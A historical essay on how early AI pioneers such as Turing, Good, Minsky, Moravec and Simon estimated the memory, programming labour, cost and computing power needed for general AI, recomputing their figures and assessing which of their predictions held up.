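# How early designers of general AI estimated what it would take, and how their estimates held up

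## What does it mean to estimate the requirements of a machine nobody has built?

A general-purpose AI system, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people handle, rather than one task such as playing chess. People have tried to design one since about 1950, when electronic computers were only a few years old, and many stated in advance what the machine would need. Some gave a memory size, others a number of programmers, a sum of money or a count of facts to type in. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave figures for storage, speed and programming labour on a single page, and designers were still producing such figures in the 1980s.

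The designers of general AI had no earlier machine on which to base their estimates, whereas an engineer estimating the steel for a new bridge can look at earlier bridges. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that such predictions concern a machine that does not exist and for which nobody has detailed plans, which leaves little room for the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test. Designers could test pieces, such as a program that proved theorems or one that played checkers, but people disagreed about whether the pieces revealed anything about the whole.

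### Requirements and dates

A requirement estimate is a claim about what a machine would need to work: computing power, memory, programs, knowledge, labour, money or new ideas. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when the machine will exist. To turn a requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to assume how fast resources will grow, who will pay and when the work will start.

An invented example shows how a requirement estimate differs from a timeline forecast. In 1960 an engineer judges that a general-purpose AI system needs a billion bits of memory and a program that takes 1,000 person-years to write, a person-year being the work one person does in a year. This is a requirement estimate, and it contains no date. To forecast a date, the engineer assumes that computers in 1960 hold a million bits, that memory doubles every two years, and that a sponsor will pay fifty programmers from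 1960 onward. Memory takes about ten doublings, or twenty years, to grow a thousandfold, and fifty programmers also need twenty years to put in 1,000 person-years, so the forecast is 1980. If the sponsor pays for only twenty-five programmers, the forecast moves to 2000, but the requirement estimate does not change. A missed date therefore does not by itself show that the designer was wrong about what the machine requires.

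A wrong estimate of the requirement can also shift the date much less when the resource grows exponentially than when it stays fixed. If memory doubles every *T* years from a present level *M*₀, a required memory *M* arrives after *T* × log₂(*M*/*M*₀) years. If the engineer's machine had really needed ten billion bits, the memory would have come less than seven years late, whereas if the program had really needed 10,000 person-years, the same fifty people would have worked for two centuries. Because hardware capacity grows exponentially, a bad guess about hardware seems to change the date little, which can make the date seem more reliable than it is. Armstrong and his co-authors discuss forecasters who name a required level of computing power and calculate the date from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They note that even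 if the law is sound, the reader still has to trust the forecaster's judgement that this level of power will lead to AI.

### What designers counted

Storage is measured in bits and speed in operations per second, and both were easy to compare with the machines of the day. Program size is measured in instructions or in computer words, the fixed-length units that a machine handles at once. Knowledge is measured by the number of entries in a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that a program can reason with. The builders of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, estimated the work partly by the number of such entries. Labour is measured in person-years and money in dollars.

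For a program that exists, anyone with the listing can read these figures from it. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives them for the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Newell had first developed in 1957 with Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw. GPS soon outgrew its first computer, which held 4,096 words, and the three recoded it for machines with about eight times as much memory. In the version that Newell documented, the problem-solving core took some 4,700 words, the material on symbolic logic took another 2,100, and the material on a river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals took 900. Most of the remaining memory went to the programming language and to working space. Both of these subjects have a handful of fixed rules, and the listing doesn't show how much memory a subject without fixed rules would need. Multiplying one or two thousand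 words by the number of subjects that an educated person knows would therefore not give a reliable estimate for a general machine.

Early cost estimates could include a wide margin of error. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces two by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good supposed that a machine good enough to start designing better ones would cost $100 million. Three years later he put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

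Missing ideas are a different sort of requirement. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, told a reporter, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He wanted the Einsteins first, and thought the work would take between five and 500 years. The decimals were a joke, but they made the serious point that ideas can't be measured in units. A designer who could list the missing ideas precisely would already have most of them. Hiring twice as many people also won't reliably produce an idea twice as fast. The biggest difficulty is that a new idea can change every other figure in the estimate, because a better method may need a thousandth of the storage or may replace written knowledge with something else.

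Armstrong and colleagues call the two kinds of work grind and insight. Grind reaches its goal through known methods and more resources, and people can often predict it quite well. Insight needs ideas that nobody has yet. As an example, they asked how one would predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote, would be solved. They treat the distinction as one of degree, and they caution that a forecast based on grind is more reliable only if somebody has made a good case that grind is enough. This caution applies to every estimate in this history.

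### Two ways a design claim can fail

Most requirement estimates rest on a claim that if design *D* gets resources *R*, it will reach capability *C*. Armstrong and colleagues classify such claims as "plans". One of their examples is a proposal to copy a person's brain into software from a detailed scan. A builder's design confidence is how certain they say they are of such a claim.

The claim can be false because the builder has underestimated *R*, in which case the design would work with more memory, labour or some other input. It can also be false because *D* cannot reach *C*, however large *R* is.

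Some designs cannot do a task on any budget, and the simplest kind of artificial neuron is an example. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. No such neuron can switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the sum is zero, so *t* must be at least zero for the neuron to stay off. For the neuron to switch on with either input alone, each weight must exceed *t*. The two weights together then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Training cannot find weights that work, because none exist. A second layer of neurons easily solves the problem, so the fix is to change *D*.

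Nobody had a proof like that, in either direction, for a design as complicated as a general-purpose AI system. When a program disappointed, its builder could blame the budget and a critic could blame the design, and the failure was consistent with both explanations. Success with more resources would prove the builder right, but another failure would not prove the critic right, since the next increase might be the one that works. The critic would therefore need an argument about the design itself, or at least evidence that returns shrink as resources grow.

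Two further things make a design claim hard to refute. The claim is conditional, so the builder has not been shown wrong if no sponsor ever supplies *R*. *C* can also be vague, and "general intelligence" was very vague.

### Symbols, search and learning

Most of the early designs belonged to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and manipulates them to reason. In one problem from Newell's guide, GPS has to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", using a set of rules for rewriting formulas. The program compares the current formula with the target, picks out a difference, and applies a rule that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If the rule does not fit yet, the program works first on making it fit. Three rewrites are enough: swapping the two sides of the "and", replacing "if not P then Q" with "P or Q", and swapping the two sides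 of the "or". McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, extended the approach beyond puzzles with the situation calculus, a logical notation for stating what is true in a situation and how an action changes it. Under this approach, estimating what a machine needs largely means working out which symbols and rules somebody must write.

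Heuristic search chooses among the rules by exploring possible solutions step by step, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, used "heuristic" for any method or trick that improves problem-solving, even if it occasionally fails. Such tricks are necessary because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If every position in a game allows *B* moves, a program that looks *D* moves ahead faces *B* to the power *D* sequences. With thirty moves per position and a depth of six, that is 729 million. A rule of thumb that narrows thirty moves to the three best leaves 729. A computer a thousand times faster would let the program that considers all thirty moves look only about two moves further. Minsky put the number of move choices in a complete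 search of chess at around 10¹²⁰. Even if all the particles of the galaxy were organised into one fast parallel computer, the search would take impossibly long. Exhaustive search would play perfect chess with enough resources, but no one could ever supply the required *R*. Estimating the speed that a search program needs therefore also meant guessing, usually without saying so, how good its rules of thumb would be.

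A machine that could learn might need less programming, because people could teach it the rest. Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. In 1959, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* showed that a program could learn to play a better game than the man who wrote it. Samuel described two routes to machine learning. The first trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, and should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He thought this was a long way off, because the networks people could then build or simulate were much smaller than the nervous systems of animals. His checkers program took the second route, which uses a highly organised design to learn only specific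 things. This is far more efficient, but the machine needs reprogramming for each new application.

Minsky described a basic technique for such machines, hill-climbing, in which the machine repeatedly makes small changes to its numerical settings in whatever direction improves the result. He valued it mainly because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings, while the effort of search tends to grow exponentially. But he doubted that it would achieve much. On hard problems, he wrote, small adjustments usually change either nothing or everything, so the machine wanders on a plateau, where no small step improves the result.

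### "General intelligence" before the term AGI

The term AGI came into common use only in the 2000s, and earlier researchers described the goal in other words. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He thought the machine could do without legs and eyes. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Neither Turing's description nor the survey's came with a theory of what intelligence consists of, and Minsky admitted in 1961 that there was no generally accepted one.

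Researchers also used "general" to describe a property of the mechanism. Newell explained that GPS was called general because it was meant to handle a wide range of tasks and because much of its organisation did not depend on the task. The program did have this organisation, but the version he documented handled only logic and the river-crossing puzzle. Many early researchers expected a general mechanism to bring wide ability with it. Muehlhauser quotes a recollection by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that the first generation believed certain great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and could be isolated in chess as well as anywhere. Someone who believed this could treat an estimate of what a chess master requires as close to an estimate for a mind, but without that belief the two estimates have little to do with each other.

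### From 1950 to the mid-1980s

Turing's paper appeared in 1950, and in 1956 a summer project at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. GPS, Samuel's checkers player and Minsky's survey all followed within five years. Muehlhauser, who read several histories of the field and traced many predictions to their sources, places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973.

The setbacks started before that period ended. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's claims in a paper for the RAND Corporation, the research institute that had sponsored GPS. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to, and the United States government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks can do, and funding for that research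 nearly ended. James Lighthill's 1973 report led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities.

Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were a slump. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. He says researchers changed their goal from general problem-solvers to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules within one narrow field. One that configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981, and American companies responded by forming a research consortium, where Cyc began.

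The commercial success had little to do with general intelligence, and Muehlhauser finds few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. McCarthy's 1971 Turing Award lecture was about generality, but he failed to get his thoughts into a form he was willing to publish. His second attempt, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), describes the problem as "almost as unsolved as ever", although many ideas had become available since 1971.

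## How did designers calculate the size of the machine, the program and the budget?

Turing, Good, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec each published estimates for a machine with general intelligence, and gave enough of their reasoning for a reader to check the calculations. Turing, Good and Moravec started from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence, while Minsky started from what an ordinary person knows. Each calculation is at most a few lines long and uses at least one input that is little better than a guess.

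### Turing's sixty programmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing first estimated how much storage a computer would need to play the imitation game well. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he inclined to the lower values. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ binary digits, at any rate against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of his 10⁹ figure, though he thought 10⁷ was already practicable.

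Turing was not worried about speed, because the parts of the machines of his day that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He counted this as a margin of safety. But he was comparing one part with one cell, and the brain has billions of cells working at once, a point I. J. Good later emphasized.

That left the programming, which Turing considered the main problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and reckoned that about sixty people working steadily "through the fifty years" might finish the job, if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. The sum is:

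60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1.095 billion digits

This matches his billion digits only if the sixty workers never take a day off. At 250 working days a year they would write 750 million digits, and finishing on time would take eighty people. The job takes about 2,700 person-years on the longer working year and 4,000 on the shorter one. Turing didn't say whether the digits he wrote each day were binary or decimal. A decimal digit is worth about 3.3 binary ones, so if he meant decimal, fewer than twenty people working every day would have been enough.

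Turing had forecast earlier in the paper that computers with about 10⁹ digits of storage would play the imitation game fairly well in about fifty years, so his team of sixty was the number needed to meet a date he had already chosen. The team size also depends heavily on the storage figure. If the game needed 10¹⁰ digits, the lowest estimate for the whole brain, sixty people would need more than 450 years, even working every day. At 10¹⁵ digits, they would need about 46 million years.

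Turing pointed out that programmers throw work away. The whole calculation also depends on a weaker assumption, that somebody has to write by hand everything the machine will store. He was not committed to that assumption. Right after giving the figure, he said a faster method seemed desirable and went on to propose one.

### The child machine

Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He thought an adult mind came from its condition at birth, its education and its other experience, so the programmer would have to write out only the condition at birth. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The blank sheets still take up storage, so he could keep his estimate of 10⁹ digits, but he hoped to avoid the labour of filling them by hand.

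Turing also considered the limits of teaching a machine by reward and punishment. The machine can learn this way if its builder makes it less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward. But if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. At one signal a second, day and night, teaching a machine a billion binary digits this way would take almost 32 years.

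Turing therefore wanted a second channel, through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language. One version of the child machine would have a complete system of logical inference built in. If the teacher told it to do its homework, the machine would store the fact that the teacher had said so. It would already hold as well established that everything the teacher says is true. From these two statements it would derive the order to do its homework, and it would be built to carry out any order it classed as well established. This machine would be quicker to teach, but it would need much more mechanism than one that started out like a blank notebook. Turing thought opinions might differ on how complex the child machine should be, and he gave no digit count for either a simple or a complex one.

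Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. He also assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a human child, so each trial could be slow. If it took five years to tell whether a machine was promising, an experimenter working on one at a time could test only ten in fifty years.

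The plan therefore replaces a known amount of programming with an unknown number of experiments. It depends most on Turing's hope that a child's mind needs little mechanism. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He told readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

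### Good's price for an artificial brain

Good's first figures come from a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, published in 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In it, he discussed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to train by reinforcement. Good mentioned the $100 million for a machine able to design a better one only in passing, introducing it with the word "say" and giving no calculation. The figure was a thousand times the $100,000 grant that Rosenblatt had recently received.

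Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years, which puts it between 1972 and 1988 counting from the lecture. His guess was conditional on someone building one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He listed reasons for both a longer and a shorter estimate. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about five billion neurons, and the chimpanzee's has almost as many, but electronic parts might be more reliable than neurons and within ten years perhaps a million times as fast. Evolution had taken a very long time, but it is wasteful and blind, whereas a designer can select intelligently. Good didn't convert any of these considerations into years, so a reader can't derive the twenty-year figure from them.

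Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good made a more definite argument. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good concluded that most of the difficulty must lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who did that could probably build the equivalent of a baby "at many times the expense", and a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

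The argument rests on the shaky assumption that evolutionary time measures engineering difficulty. Evolution was not directed at producing humans, and most of those billions of years may have gone into things a designer could skip, such as cells that reproduce themselves. The last step may also have been quick because of something about brains that an engineer would find hard to copy. Even if the ordering is right, "many times the expense" could mean ten times or ten thousand, which is too vague to set a budget.

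Good estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million. He went this high because the cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. This works out at five cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite. He added that he might have overestimated, since future electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. If one part could do the work of a million neurons by handling each in turn, ten thousand parts would cover the cortex. He did not show how he combined the neuron count and the speed to get 8.7. He gave the date as 1978, which is his 1958 guess of twenty years without the error range.

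Good's estimate rose sharply in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 from talks he had begun giving in October 1962. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He suggested that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. This was twenty times the top of his earlier range. He still assumed about ten billion neurons, but his price per neuron was 200 times what it had been in 1962. The new figure was for a complete simulation, and he didn't claim that the first machine would have to be one. His neuron count was too low. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, as Muehlhauser notes, so at ten dollars each the total would be $860 billion.

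To justify spending on this scale, Good estimated the machine's value in "keynes", a unit based on another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine, he thought, might be worth a million keynes. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and thought that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first. On these figures, spending £10⁸ on a machine worth £10¹⁷ would be justified if the chance of success were better than one in a billion, so a hundredfold error in the cost would hardly affect the decision. But this assumes that the machine's value is positive, and Good wrote that the sign was uncertain because the machine might make the human race redundant.

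He also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He did not explain how he arrived at the doubling. It replaced the 1962 estimate that a "small further percentage" separated an ordinary baby from a Newton.

Good's reasoning about neurons is more careful than his price estimates. He expected computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, and eventually to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain. At that speed, a machine that does one thing at a time could do the work of a million neurons by handling each in turn. But the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions where it receives signals from others. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts active at once. He still thought it "just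 possible" that a conventional design would do, because the brain may duplicate a lot of work to compensate for neurons that fail or die, and a machine with reliable parts could avoid this.

The weakest assumption in all these estimates is that a builder with enough parts will be able to make them think. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, objected in 1963, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good had given an answer in his lecture, which was that a large enough random network will already contain every smaller network anyone could need, and training can strengthen the useful ones. Randomness, he wrote, might solve some design problems by evading them. On this view, it makes sense to price the parts without a wiring diagram. But Good had no trained network to show that this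 worked, and said that as far as he knew, Rosenblatt's experimental results had not yet been properly reported.

He also had reason to doubt that a small network would show whether a large one would work. In 1959 he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to the critical size, and in a note to the 1962 essay he passed on a colleague's warning that experiments on artificial neural nets may be very misleading when the nets have too few components. On this reasoning, a sponsor would have to pay for most of the machine before finding out whether it worked.

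Good later pushed his dates back. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he estimated that one would arrive in 1994, plus or minus ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with 20 in his 1958 estimate and 16 in his 1962 estimate. Part of the delay may come from a stricter definition, since his target changed slightly, from a "really useful artificial brain" to an ultraintelligent machine.

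### Minsky's count of facts

Good had also written in 1965 that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which is about one every two and a half waking minutes for seventy years. He thought a computer could already store that many without much difficulty, but the hard part was finding the right one at the right moment.

In the introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of papers on programs that deal with meaning, Minsky tried to estimate how much knowledge common sense requires. He left out specialised knowledge and listed the geometry and mechanics of everyday things, the uses and properties of a few thousand objects, and facts about people and organisations. He suggested hundreds of facts about hundreds of people, thousands of facts about tens of people, and tens of facts about thousands of people. Dreyfus (1992) quotes the passage at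 length in *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

He looked for an upper limit rather than adding these up, and based it on how quickly he ran out of examples. He wrote that one can find fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand "links" each, and that one cannot find a hundred things that one knows a thousand things about, or a thousand things with a full hundred new links each. All three products come to 100,000, which was his estimate of the elements of knowledge a machine would need to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, if properly organised, should be enough for "a very great intelligence". He added, "If my argument does not convince you, multiply the figures by ten."

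The three limits do not quite give Minsky's total. A person who knew ten areas with ten thousand links each, ninety more things with a thousand each, and nine hundred more with a hundred each would be roughly at all three limits and have 280,000 links, which is still within his factor of ten. The vagueness of words like "hundreds" is a bigger problem. Minsky's three groups of facts about people come to 30,000 if "tens", "hundreds" and "thousands" mean ten, one hundred and one thousand, but 750,000 if they mean fifty, five hundred and five thousand, and people are only one of his categories.

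Minsky's later estimates were higher. In an article on common sense for *Communications of the ACM*, he supposed that perhaps a thousand of our most common words link to thousands of other concepts, which makes millions of units for language alone. In the section "Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning" of his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, he allowed about a million items for each important realm of knowledge. He could easily think of a dozen realms but not a hundred, so he arrived at a few dozen million items. Even the larger of his 1968 figures, multiplied by ten as he had advised, is below that total.

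The number of elements affects the budget because somebody has to supply them. Minsky's passage gives no labour figure, but an invented rate can show the rough scale. If one person needs ten minutes to work out an element and type it in, and works 2,000 hours a year, then 100,000 elements take about eight person-years and ten million take more than eight hundred. Cyc's builders later made a real estimate of this kind.

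All these figures rest on the weakest assumption in Minsky's estimate, that knowledge comes in separate pieces that can be counted. Dreyfus argued that Minsky had presupposed this by asking about the size of a "mass" of knowledge. To recognise a chair, in his example, a person draws on the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired, and none of these is easier to isolate as a fact than the chair is. If he was right, a longer list of facts would not help. He added that even if knowledge did consist of facts, a machine would still have to find the relevant ones in a reasonable time. Minsky had admitted that classifying knowledge plausibly takes immense effort even within one field, but he saw no reason to think that anyone could be intelligent without a large, organised body of knowledge.

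### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on stereoscopic vision, getting a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, but the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. Matching the rest of the nervous system was clearly even further out of reach. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls how this led him to estimate the computing power needed, and how he later revised the estimate twice.

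His first method was to estimate the number of switching operations in the brain and compare them with switching in computer circuits. This gave roughly a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, a million times more than the one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) that AI researchers' computers could run. He also noted that the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to a cent in 1970, and that Intel was now putting a whole computer on one chip. He thought someone could perhaps connect a million of these chips. An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, he thought, could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and researchers could use it as it grew to evolve the programs.

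In May 1976, Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that AI needed far more computing power. A related essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, said that researchers had avoided acknowledging the shortage, partly for fear of losing funding. McCarthy, his adviser, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that present computers might be enough if people programmed them well. They disagreed about whether computing power or ideas were scarce, so an estimate of operations per second could not have settled the question.

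By the mid-1980s Moravec had replaced the count of switches with a comparison of function. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing of its own before it sends anything to the brain, and people who work on robot vision have written programs for much the same job. In his book on robots, Moravec (1998) gives the inputs. The retina's output cables carry a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it deals with about ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

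1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

In the 1980s Moravec had started from the same billion operations per second for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which multiplied the figure by only ten thousand. This gave ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Cray supercomputers, an estimate he repeats in *The Universal Robot*. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His two changes of method each raised the estimate tenfold, so it grew a hundredfold in about twenty years, though neither change depended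 on learning what the rest of the brain does.

Scaling by volume and scaling by neuron count are both defensible. A larger neuron may have more connections and so do more work, which favours volume, but some of the extra volume may be wiring and support, which favours the count. A more serious weakness is that both methods treat the whole brain as if it were retina. Moravec could estimate the computing power needed to match the retina because people understood its function well enough to write an efficient program for it. Nobody could do that for the parts of the brain that plan or use language. His figure is also for programs that match what brain tissue achieves without copying it cell by cell. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculates that his total allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably not enough to simulate a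 real one. Later researchers who started from neurons or synapses reached other totals.

Changes in Moravec's estimate of the computing power required had little effect on his timeline. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. After raising the requirement tenfold, he expected a $1,000 machine to meet it by about 2030, because the cost of computing had started to fall faster. By 2004 a university had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about six million dollars, to run more than ten trillion operations per second. This met his 1980s requirement but did not test his claim, because machines of that size were not available for robotics work. The robot vehicles he was then helping to build ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

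The table lists the main figures, with the doubt that each man attached to his own.

| Estimate | Unit | Method | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: 10⁹ | binary digits of storage | Low estimate of the brain's storage, reduced because most of it probably serves vision | Would be "surprised" if the game needed more |
| Turing, 1950: 60 people for 50 years | workers and years | Storage divided by his own daily output | "Might" be enough, if no work went to waste |
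| Good, 1959: 100 million | dollars | None given | "Say" |
| Good, 1959: 20 | years | Informal weighing of neurons, electronics and evolution | Multiply or divide by 1.5, if it happens within a century |
| Good, 1962: about 500 million | dollars | Neurons and dendrites in the cortex | Tenfold either way, perhaps too high |
| Good, 1965: 100 billion | dollars | Ten billion neurons at ten dollars each | "Might" be enough |
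| Good, 1970: 1994 | date | An argument he had published earlier | Ten years either way |
| Minsky, 1968, quoted by Dreyfus: 100,000 for good sense, 1 million for great intelligence | elements of knowledge | Introspective count | Multiply by ten if unconvinced |
| Moravec, 1970s: 10¹² | operations per second | Switching operations in the brain | "A rough number" |
| Moravec, 1980s: 10¹³ | operations per second | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | No range in his 2004 account |
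| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ | instructions per second | Retina, scaled up by volume | "About" |

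## What did the founders predict in public, and which famous quotations hold up?

Most of the best-known predictions from the early years of AI gave a date but no figures for storage, labour or cost, so readers can't check the arithmetic behind them as they can with Turing's or Moravec's. They can still check whether the person really said it, what it meant in context, and whether it came true.

### Simon's four predictions for 1967

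On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as their joint work. Operations researchers used mathematics to plan things like production schedules, and Simon told them that computers were starting to solve the vaguer problems that executives settle by judgement. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

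1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Simon based his predictions on recent results and the speed of research. *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints his evidence. He admitted that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One program could tell the letter A from the letter O. The Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and Shaw, found proofs in formal logic. Other computers could design small electric motors, play checkers fairly well or play rudimentary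 chess. Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would come to match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date for this.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected the following year in a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He offered would-be prophets a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words in exactly the sense that applies to people.

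In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni* (Stewart, 1994), Simon said that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, but their published wording makes that hard to accept.

For music, he cited two pieces that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. He had played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 talk he had already mentioned the Illinois computer's music and a "competent judge" who called it aesthetically interesting. By that standard, the prediction was already true when he made it. He had predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value", and a few musicians' interest falls short of that.

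The theorem prediction also became easier to meet when he retold it in 1994. He recalled predicting that a computer would prove a significant theorem, leaving out the words "discover" and "new". The Logic Theorist did find one proof better than the published one, as Minsky recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH around 1990, but the theorem was already in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A much better candidate came in 1996, when a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Because people had posed the question, the program still didn't discover what to prove.

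Simon conceded to Stewart that one could quibble about the word "most" in the psychology prediction, but the evidence raises larger doubts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found that as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking on its computer. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon wrote to them that most of his psychology colleagues at Carnegie "did not become believers". Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and their acceptance of that general idea doesn't show that most theories had become programs.

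Chess took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, although his title was not at stake. Simon had told Stewart three years earlier that he was off "by a factor of four", which proved exactly right. His excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came. If so, he got the date wrong because he overestimated that effort, and he could still have been right about what a champion program needed.

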